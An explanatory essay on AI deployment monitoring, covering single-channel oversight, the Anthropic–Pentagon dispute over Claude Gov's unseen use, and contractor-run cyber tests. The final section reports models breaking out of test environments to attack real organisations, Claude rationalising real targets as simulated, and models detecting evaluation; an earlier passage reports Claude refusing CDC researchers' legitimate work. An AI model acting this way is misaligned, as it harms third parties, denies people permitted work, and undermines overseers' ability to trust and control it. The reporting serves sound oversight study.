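# Reliance on a single auditor, contractor or integrator to monitor AI deployments

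## Who monitors an AI deployment, and when one party is the only channel

Monitoring an AI deployment means gathering information about how an AI system behaves, and how people use it, once it is doing real work. The people responsible for the system seldom gather all of this information themselves. For example, a hospital may buy a transcription tool from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. The hospital will often learn about faults from the vendor. The company that trained the model may never see the hospital's traffic, and a health regulator may know only what one of these three chooses to report.

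It is not settled who should monitor AI deployments. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "Who Monitors?" among the open questions. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. The obstacles it records include poor sharing of incident information and the difficulty of keeping logs across distributed infrastructure.

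### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose an employee of an insurance company types a question into a claims assistant. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. A software firm, the integrator, built the assistant and runs it inside the insurer's systems. The assistant adds instructions and documents to the question and sends the resulting prompt to a cloud provider, which runs the model on its own machines. The developer trained the model and supplied the cloud provider with a copy. The answer, or output, goes back to the employee through the assistant. Real chains are often shorter, since some developers sell access directly and some deployers build their own tools.

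The employee sees one question and one answer. She knows whether the answer was useful, but nobody else in the chain will learn that unless she reports it. The integrator can log the full prompt, the output, what the software did next, and the user's name. The insurer can get those logs if its contract provides for them, and it collects complaints and incident reports from its own staff and customers.

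The cloud provider handles every prompt and output and can score each for risk. Microsoft, for instance, uses classifiers (models that sort text by type of harm) to assign severity levels to both. The provider also holds account data, but if the account belongs to the integrator, the provider may not know which insurer sent a suspicious request, let alone which employee. Amazon Web Services sends its questions about possible violations to the email address on the account, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

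The data a developer can see depends on how customers access its model. Bedrock is the AWS service that runs other companies' models. AWS says it copies each developer's model, and the software needed to run it, into accounts that AWS's own team operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to the logs, prompts or outputs. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts and outputs with OpenAI when it hosts OpenAI's models.

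When a customer buys directly from Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic itself stores 30 days of traffic to its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos lines of Claude, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The comparison below also covers the rules for Claude on Bedrock, from AWS's *Data retention*, and a scheme for business customers, from Anthropic's September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

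| Route to the model | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who reviews them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Automated systems, then a small set of approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, then AWS staff | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | AWS |
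| OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft | Microsoft, samples for abuse review | Automated systems, then Microsoft employees | Microsoft |
| Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it wishes, in its own cloud account | Anthropic's automated systems, then the customer's staff | Anthropic |

These arrangements can change. In June 2026 AWS still offered a setting that let it share customers' data with developers, and it required that setting for certain models. InfoQ (2026) reported that the requirement for Claude Fable came from Anthropic rather than AWS. By November AWS had relabelled the setting "legacy" and stated that it shares no content with developers. On paper, Anthropic gained and lost access to Bedrock traffic within months, and a customer who had read the rules only in June would have been out of date by November.

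### Testing, monitoring, auditing, enforcement

"Oversight" covers four tasks that people often run together, and a party that does one of them may do none of the others.

Developers do most of the testing before a model's release, in a controlled setting. They sometimes hire a contractor or invite an assessor, an outside party that studies the model without certifying it against a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes three kinds of outside work: checking the developer's own tests, applying new methods, and only providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. Even the best pre-release testing is limited because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, real users do things no tester thought of, and some models, Rao and colleagues note, have detected that they were being evaluated.

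Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of AI systems in use, after testing ends, into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how well it serves the people who deal with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The cloud records in the table mainly serve the fourth kind, monitoring for attack and misuse. A classifier built to catch attempted cyberattacks won't detect a claims assistant that misreads insurance policies, so an insurer that relies only on its cloud provider's monitoring has no monitoring for its own most likely problem.

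Auditing compares a company's systems and conduct with its claims or with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices. The paper says that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and that the deepest reviews to date reached only the lowest of its four levels of assurance. It leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models. The insurer would therefore learn little from a clean audit of the developer about the integrator it deals with.

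Enforcement is the power to act on a finding. AWS can suspend a customer's access, and a regulator can bring a case if a law allows one. A testing contractor can usually only report what it finds. When someone assures a board that "a third party monitors the system", the board has reason to ask which of the four tasks that party performs, because the phrase could describe a two-week test that ended before the product launched.

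### What makes a channel single

A monitoring channel is a route by which information about a system's behaviour or use reaches someone who can act on it. An overseer has a single channel when it has only one such route, or several that depend on the same source. Whether a deployment has a single channel therefore depends on which overseer is meant. In the insurance example, the insurer may have the integrator's logs, complaints from its own staff and the cloud provider's warnings. The developer may have only what the cloud provider passes on, and the public may have only what the insurer's press office releases.

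A single channel can fail even when the party running it is honest. NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition systems and had no stake in the vendors' success. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that for years NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. NIST began measuring these differences only after outside researchers published their own audit, *Gender Shades*.

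The law sometimes creates the single channel by naming one body or one narrow class of bodies. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Raji and colleagues read it in 2022, reserved outside access for academic researchers, while several American bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission. One of those bills proposed 75 new posts at the agency, which implied that it could not yet do the job. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this arrangement avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution.

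Contracts also make one party the only channel, though less visibly. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly work under bespoke, confidential agreements whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. A clause that confines data to one provider's cloud prevents anyone else, including the developer, from reading it. Classified work restricts access further. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, a federal judge found in August 2026 that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models in national security systems.

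A shortage of qualified assessors has the same effect, though no one intends it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that few outside organisations can assess the most capable models rigorously and securely. Several developers may therefore hire the same contractor, each believing it chose independently.

Reliance on a single channel is hardest to spot when an overseer seems to have several. A deployer may read the developer's safety report, an outside reviewer's opinion of that report and a consultant's summary of both. If the reviewer worked from the developer's documents and ran no tests, all three rest on one set of facts. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, observes that such documents show how a safeguard was meant to work rather than how it performs in operation. A second reviewer working from the same evidence can catch bad reasoning but cannot tell whether a log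 is missing.

### Five questions to put to any channel

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that they differ widely in design, which makes the word "audit" a poor guide to what one is worth. Five questions, most of which follow from the features they compared, do better:

1. Who chooses the monitor?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who grants it access?
4. Who receives its report?
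5. Who may publish the report?

Audit labels can hide how independent an auditor is. By convention, a company does a first-party audit on itself, its contractual partner or someone the partner hires does a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent outsider does a third-party audit. But a consultant whom the company selects and pays can also be called a third party. Raji and colleagues reserve the word "external" for overseers with no employment or contractual tie to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators today tend to depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

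Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic designs and runs the automated detection at no charge, while a customer that keeps the data in its own cloud account pays its cloud provider for storage. The customer can hold the encryption keys and set the access rules. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and the announcement doesn't require them to tell anyone else. This design is sensible when an intruder uses stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the party with the most reason to hide it. In either case, the customer would be a regulator's only channel for learning about the misuse.

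### Why people choose one channel

Most organisations with a single monitor have one because of the expense and paperwork of adding another, not because they are careless. Audits cost more when they are meant to give more confidence. Paperwork increases with each extra monitor that handles data. Businesses told Anthropic that to add one more trusted data vendor they must notify all of their customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. A bank with thousands of clients would be reluctant to do all this for a second monitor.

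Secrecy matters even more in some industries. Law firms hold privileged material and drug companies hold safety reports. Rules restrict who may see either, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. When AWS briefly provided for sharing Bedrock data with model developers, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected in a piece for Securosis that customers had valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between them and those developers. However, Microsoft acknowledges that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" when a customer obtains an exemption from human review.

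Using a single monitor also makes responsibility clearer. A sole monitor with a clear mandate cannot assume that somebody else has dealt with an alert, and a deployer with one contractor knows whom to call in an emergency. Where few firms have the necessary skill, a deployer that insists on a second assessor may get a worse one, and the first may have to spend time explaining the system to it.

The strongest technical argument for a single monitor is that some attacks are invisible in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each taken alone may look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can stretch over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping 30 days of traffic. The reasoning is sound, because if five monitors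 each hold a fifth of the requests, all five may miss a pattern that one monitor with the whole record would catch. This supports keeping the records together, but it does not require that only one party read them or receive the alerts.

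## What a developer can see when an integrator runs its model

The company that trains a model may have no access to the records of its use. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude on US military networks. Much of that work is classified, but a legal dispute made some details public. In early 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over its limits on military use of Claude and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts, and both sides had to tell judges who could see what.

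The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Her description of the technology rests mostly on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, the chief science officer and the head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to play down its access, because a supplier that cannot reach its product cannot switch it off during a battle. But the Pentagon, which controls the networks and could have pointed to any hidden access that it knew of, did not rebut the statements. It had also ordered an audit of its Anthropic software for intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any. The account is probably right, even though it comes from one side.

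### The route from Anthropic to a military user

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. Anthropic delivers a model either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract with the government) and takes no further part in the deployment.

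Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, names Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform as two of the routes by which Claude reaches classified users. Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments and businesses, is the integrator here, and its software controls what goes into a prompt and what happens to the answer. Albergotti, who had talked to people at Palantir, puts the language model's share of a typical customised application at 10 to 20 percent. If that is right, even someone who read every prompt to Claude would see only a small part of what the application does.

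Before the military can use a new Claude model, the model has to pass security tests and evaluations that the cloud provider and the Pentagon each run. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of a baseline model and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise this work, but it answers questions and responds to any feedback the Pentagon sends.

Once Claude Gov is installed, it doesn't change. Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon has to test and approve before installing. This protects the Pentagon from unannounced changes. But if Claude Gov makes a mistake in the field, Anthropic won't find out unless someone tells it, and even then it cannot correct the copy in use.

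### What became of Claude's three protections

The district court compared the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers of protection, with the version the Pentagon uses. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the second lawsuit in April, adds some detail.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model before delivery, with some different limits, so that it will handle classified material |
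| Live safeguards | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

Of the three, only training works in much the same way on both versions, and Anthropic finishes it before military use begins.

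A developer would normally learn about misuse from its live safeguards. On Claude Gov, the software still produces a risk score for each prompt, but the score never reaches Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" on military deployments. (A probe is a tool that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity.) It also cannot view the prompts. Judge Lin's findings do not identify anyone who reads the scores. The Pentagon has a monitoring channel only if someone, such as an officer or a Palantir engineer, reviews them. If nobody does, a board or congressional committee that heard "every prompt gets a risk score" would be badly misled.

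By January 2026, the version of the usage policy that applied to the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other uses, but it had always contained the two bans in the table. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. Anthropic would learn of a violation only from the party responsible, another participant, or the press.

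A promise of this kind can still have some effect when a customer asks before acting. In 2025, according to Albergotti, Anthropic turned down requests from contractors that worked with federal law enforcement and wanted to use its tools for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic could refuse because these contractors asked, but it could not have detected one that interpreted the policy loosely and went ahead.

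### What the Pentagon sees, and what it has to take on trust

The Pentagon, by contrast, can see how the model is used but not how Anthropic trained it. It can keep the prompts and answers, and it knows which operation they served. It also has the results of its own tests and knows things that no log would contain, such as whether an officer acted on an answer. But it cannot be certain that training left nothing harmful in the model.

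Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March 2026 to justify the designation. He warned that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might hide biases or backdoors. He also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and repeated this in a sworn declaration on 17 March. His next declaration, a week later, omitted the claim. The government's lawyers eventually told the district court that Anthropic's live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said it worried instead that someone at Anthropic might train a future version to misbehave in ways that testers would miss.

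Judge Lin was unimpressed because the government offered no evidence that its testing would fail to catch such a model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system of the same kind. Both points count against singling out Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence that the tests are good enough. A model might still behave well on every prompt that imitates a real task and badly on some rare input that nobody tried, even though the Pentagon didn't prove this in court. So the Pentagon has a good view of what Claude does but depends on the developer to understand why.

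The Pentagon itself relied on one source in this case. Military regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before the secretary can designate a supplier under the law that Judge Lin was applying. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, the company he was assessing. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation, but the regulations had not changed. His memorandum was the only analysis behind the decision, and its central technical claim was wrong. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could readily have corrected the error if anyone had shown it the memorandum first. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then notified congressional committees in six identical letters, which gave them only the memorandum's conclusion and left out the discussion of milder alternatives that the law required.

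### The disputed conversation between Anthropic and Palantir

In January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti reports that Claude, running inside Palantir's software, appeared on the screens of officials who were following the operation, although he thinks it played no meaningful part in the raid. Accounts of what happened next differ.

In the Pentagon's account, which a senior defence official gave Albergotti, an Anthropic official brought up the operation at one of the company's regular check-ins with Palantir soon after the raid. A senior Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in it. The executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist such uses and told the Pentagon. Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange led to the rupture between Anthropic and the military.

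Anthropic's spokesman called the account false. He said the company had not discussed the operation with any industry partner, or expressed concerns about it, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out some conversation about the operation.

Michael's account of the episode changed as the case moved through the courts. In his memorandum he wrote that "Anthropic leadership" had questioned a use of Claude that the company's existing contract clearly permitted. In his later declaration he described a comment that one unnamed executive had made to a vendor of operational support software. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, its legality, its morality or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Dario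 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Judge Lin's order does not name the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan but specific account of the second case, says Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports identifying it as the Maduro raid. The appeals judges viewed the company's statements less favorably, relying on evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If this is the same episode, a remark that worried one executive in January was being treated as a formal objection by September.

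The public evidence doesn't settle whose account of the conversation is right, but it does show how much both sides relied on the integrator. Anthropic could not look up how the military had used Claude in the raid, so a check-in with Palantir was one of the few ways it might find out. The Pentagon learned of Anthropic's supposed disapproval from a Palantir executive's impression of a conversation. Palantir had its own interests, since it refuses on principle to restrict how governments use its products, and defence officials were hinting that they might bar subcontractors like Palantir from using Anthropic's models. This doesn't mean that the executive misreported anything. But Amodei and Michael had been writing to each other since early December, and asking directly would have been more reliable than using a second-hand impression.

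The harm may also last. Judge Lin observed that Anthropic differed from other suppliers in asking questions and publicly explaining why it refused the Pentagon's terms. A developer's staff who have seen one question at a routine meeting contribute to a government blacklisting will hesitate to ask another. If they stop asking, the developer loses one of its few sources of information about military use, even if no contract has changed.

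### What Anthropic claimed to know

Anthropic sounded more confident in its public statements in February than in its later court filings. Its spokesman told Albergotti that agencies including the Pentagon were using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy". A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was able to check. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court in its brief that it had no "direct visibility into how the model is being used" in operational deployments, and that it could influence its models only before the military started using them.

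The two statements can both be honest. Anthropic may have meant that its partners had agreed to the policy and that nobody had reported a breach. It may also have relied on assurances from Palantir or from officials, which the word "direct" in the brief allows for. But "we know of no violation" would have been more accurate than saying the use was in line with the policy, because a developer that sees no prompts would know of no violation whether or not one had occurred.

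Some of Anthropic's other reassurances have the same weakness. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. The company's head of public sector testified that, outside the negotiations over the restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Both statements relied on what customers had chosen to tell the company. They may well be true, and the second fits the Pentagon's evident wish to keep using the model, but an officer who gave up on Claude after a refusal and did the work by hand might never have told Anthropic.

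In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude model, which refused some prompts from the agency's researchers. Anthropic heard of the problem and worked with the government and outside partners to fix it. Users complain when a tool refuses to do their work, but they have less reason to complain when it helps them with something the policy forbids. A developer that depends on customer feedback will therefore hear a good deal about excessive caution and very little about misuse.

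### Should a supplier be able to see military operations?

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not supervise how the armed forces use what they buy. From the autumn of 2025 it insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth answered that the military had other vendors, who would "never hold any veto power" over it.

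The practical fear is that planners could build an operation around Palantir's software and discover halfway through that a supplier's rule forbids the next step. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. In a loose precedent, Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation.

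Anthropic replied that it had no such power and did not want it. Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He told Michael that the restrictions came from what the company knew about how its models behave and where they fail. He said Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. In surveillance, he said, it might gather more about Americans than its user had intended, and existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such data.

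The two sides clashed most directly over an offer Anthropic made at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael recalled that the military would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two bans, which he described as a demand for a role in approving operations. Anthropic denied ever wanting such a role, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself. She was right that Michael's claim was too broad. But for the two forbidden uses, an exception that the military has to request by phone is a kind of approval, and an officer would understandably hate having to ask for it.

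Albergotti compares the developer to a fighter jet manufacturer, which tells the air force that a plane becomes unreliable above a certain acceleration but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will ever exceed it. That is a fair objection to how Anthropic framed its limits. But a manufacturer can correct its stated limit only if it hears about planes that failed below it. On that reading, the developer's interest is in receiving reports of failures, which it can do without the power to stop its model from being used.

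People in the dispute kept confusing the ability to see into a deployment with the ability to interrupt it. Musk could interrupt a service he ran, while Anthropic could neither see into the Pentagon's deployment nor interrupt it. In a third arrangement, the developer or an independent official would read a record afterwards but could not intervene. That would meet much of the Pentagon's objection to a veto, but it would not solve the problem of secrecy, which is why proposals for shared logs often send them to an inspector general rather than to the company.

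OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Amodei attacked the agreement in a memorandum to his staff, dated 27 February, that the news site The Information published a few days later. The district court quotes him dismissing the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His verdict is poor evidence about the layer's quality, because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. Claude Gov also has a safety layer, in the sense that software scores the prompts, so OpenAI would be better placed than Anthropic only if its own staff could read what its layer detects, or if someone outside the chain of command had to tell them. A filter that blocks some requests without reporting them would limit misuse but would not show OpenAI what the military was trying to do.

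### Influence without sight: the second court's view

On 25 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in the other lawsuit, upholding the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The court applied a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law in Judge Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive.

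Anthropic can influence a deployment that it cannot see, because it shapes the model's habits during training. If it trains Claude to decline a certain kind of task, Claude may decline it years later on a classified network without anyone at Anthropic knowing about the request. This timing resolves much of the apparent contradiction between two judges. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technologically. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

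It is less clear how far this happened on the military's own version of Claude. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the CDC episode, and the CDC was using the commercial model. Claude Gov has different limits so that it will do work the standard model may refuse. But the Pentagon cannot inspect the model's training, or predict from a few refusals in testing how it will react to a situation no tester imagined. The majority thought it reasonable for the military to worry that a critical system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had passed the act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

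A developer that cannot monitor its model can prevent uses it considers dangerous only by training the model to refuse them. The D.C. Circuit has now treated such training as a form of manipulation that can justify excluding the supplier. A developer that wants military contracts may respond by training its model to refuse less, and it will have no monitoring to detect the dangerous uses that the model then allows.

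Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. An earlier government appeal against a preliminary order in Judge Lin's case had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

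The Pentagon has been trying to remove Claude. In March its chief information officer gave all departments 180 days to do so, a deadline that passed in early September. Judge Lin's August order still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". After the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* advised contractors that the government may keep requiring them to stop using Claude in federal work. The rulings permit the removal but do not establish that it is complete, and Anthropic is poorly placed to check because it cannot see the networks.

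### The same loss of sight in civilian use

A developer can lose sight of how its model is used when a cloud provider resells it, even outside classified networks. Under AWS's late-2026 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic is about as unable to read a bank's prompts as those of a military user on a classified network. For the most capable models, oversight is still better in the bank's case, because AWS, a party outside the bank, can review the traffic with its own systems and staff.

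Zero data retention goes further. Under this contract term, the company that serves the model does not keep prompts and answers once it has finished processing them. A classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later review what a suspicious account was doing or search old traffic for a newly discovered attack. Customers with privileged or medical records have good reasons to want this, but it removes the history that a monitor needs to catch misuse spread over many requests.

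These two arrangements can combine. Suppose a hospital buys a record-keeping tool from a software firm, and the tool uses a model through a cloud provider that keeps no record of the traffic. The developer doesn't see the traffic either. If the software firm logs the prompts, it holds the only full record, and the hospital will see as much of it as the contract allows. If the firm keeps no logs, the only evidence is what the tool wrote into the patients' files.

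The government's attempt to drop Claude showed how hard it can be even to list where a model is being used. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations for federal contractors told the district court that their members faced a compliance crisis, with no clear guidance on what to do about products that already included work done with Claude's help. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

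An agency that has to search its own systems to find where it uses Claude cannot have been giving Anthropic a full account of that use. When an integrator replaces one model with another, the new developer receives none of what the old one knew about the customer, such as which prompts had caused trouble. Only the integrator ran both models, so the customer and the new developer have to rely on what it remembers.

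## One testing contractor for several developers

An integrator can be a developer's main source of information about its model, as Palantir was for Anthropic. A contractor can be that source for several competing developers at once. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a security company, to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. During those tests, models from all four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems, and none of the developers noticed at the time.

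These tests took place before release, so they are only an analogy for monitoring deployments. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure what a model can do without them, and Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But the business relationship resembles that of several insurers relying on the same integrator, because the contractor controls the machines and each customer knows little about what happens to the others.

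### The fault in the test environments

In these exercises, a model has to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular built the networks. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the machines did have internet access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In a few runs, models went beyond the invented network and attacked real systems.

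Irregular had also given one invented company a name that matched a real web domain, and models from more than one developer attacked the real site. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one.

Anthropic knew what its prompt said and Irregular could inspect the machines, but evidently nobody checked the prompt against the machines before the tests began. The work was also rushed, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at a conference in London, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

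### Who knew, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published their own accounts. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) quotes the short statement Meta issued. Google's dates come from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

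| Developer | When it happened | Who alerted the developer | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One incident in January 2026, three in April or later | Its own staff, from its own records | 24 July for three incidents, August for the January one | 30 July for three, 9 September for the January one |
| OpenAI | OpenAI gave no date | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
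| Meta | Meta gave no date | Irregular | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular | End of July | 18 September |

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates all the incidents to May, but that cannot be right for Anthropic's.

Anthropic was the only developer to find its own incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate breach, in which its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records on 23 July to see whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified three incidents the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

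Anthropic says neither company knew of the fault before this search. If so, Irregular very probably warned the other three developers because one customer had read its own files. OpenAI's disclosure of one breach had led, through two other companies, to OpenAI learning of another.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims described in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A public software registry automatically removed some harmful code that Claude had uploaded, but 15 real machines had already run it, and the removal did not lead anyone to trace the code to Irregular's test.

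Google told the authorities and made sure the three organisations affected by its models knew. It did not think the incidents required public disclosure, so the public found out only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. A regulator might therefore have known about the incidents before Google's customers did. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, said that the model had stopped in all three instances, but outsiders cannot check this.

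### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In the most serious incident, Claude attacked the same organisation in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

Checking a sample of the records is a poor way to find events this rare. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests, and that its wider security work had missed third-party evaluations "above all". It didn't give the sample size, but a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 47 percent chance of including any of the six, and a random hundredth a 6 percent chance.

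Anthropic therefore always had a second way to detect problems, because it could read the transcripts itself without waiting for a report from Irregular. This access did not help until Anthropic searched the transcripts properly. It then found in about a day what months of testing had not revealed.

The first count was too low. In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set. The company discovered the omission in August while gathering material for a planned independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the revised total of four incidents in seven runs, all in tests that the same contractor had built.

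So the prospect of an outside reader helped before that reader had reported anything. Anthropic might have found the gap anyway, but it had already published its first results and had less reason to go through the files again.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cyberattacks. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

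The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* overstates how much work it takes a company to know what its models have done, because it uses the 481 million figure as the measure. Anthropic had found all four incidents before the largest search began. Scanning the 481 million transcripts gave it more confidence that it had not missed a fifth incident.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, largely because Claude had written in its reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic's models had behaved recklessly. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based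 on what Claude said it believed.

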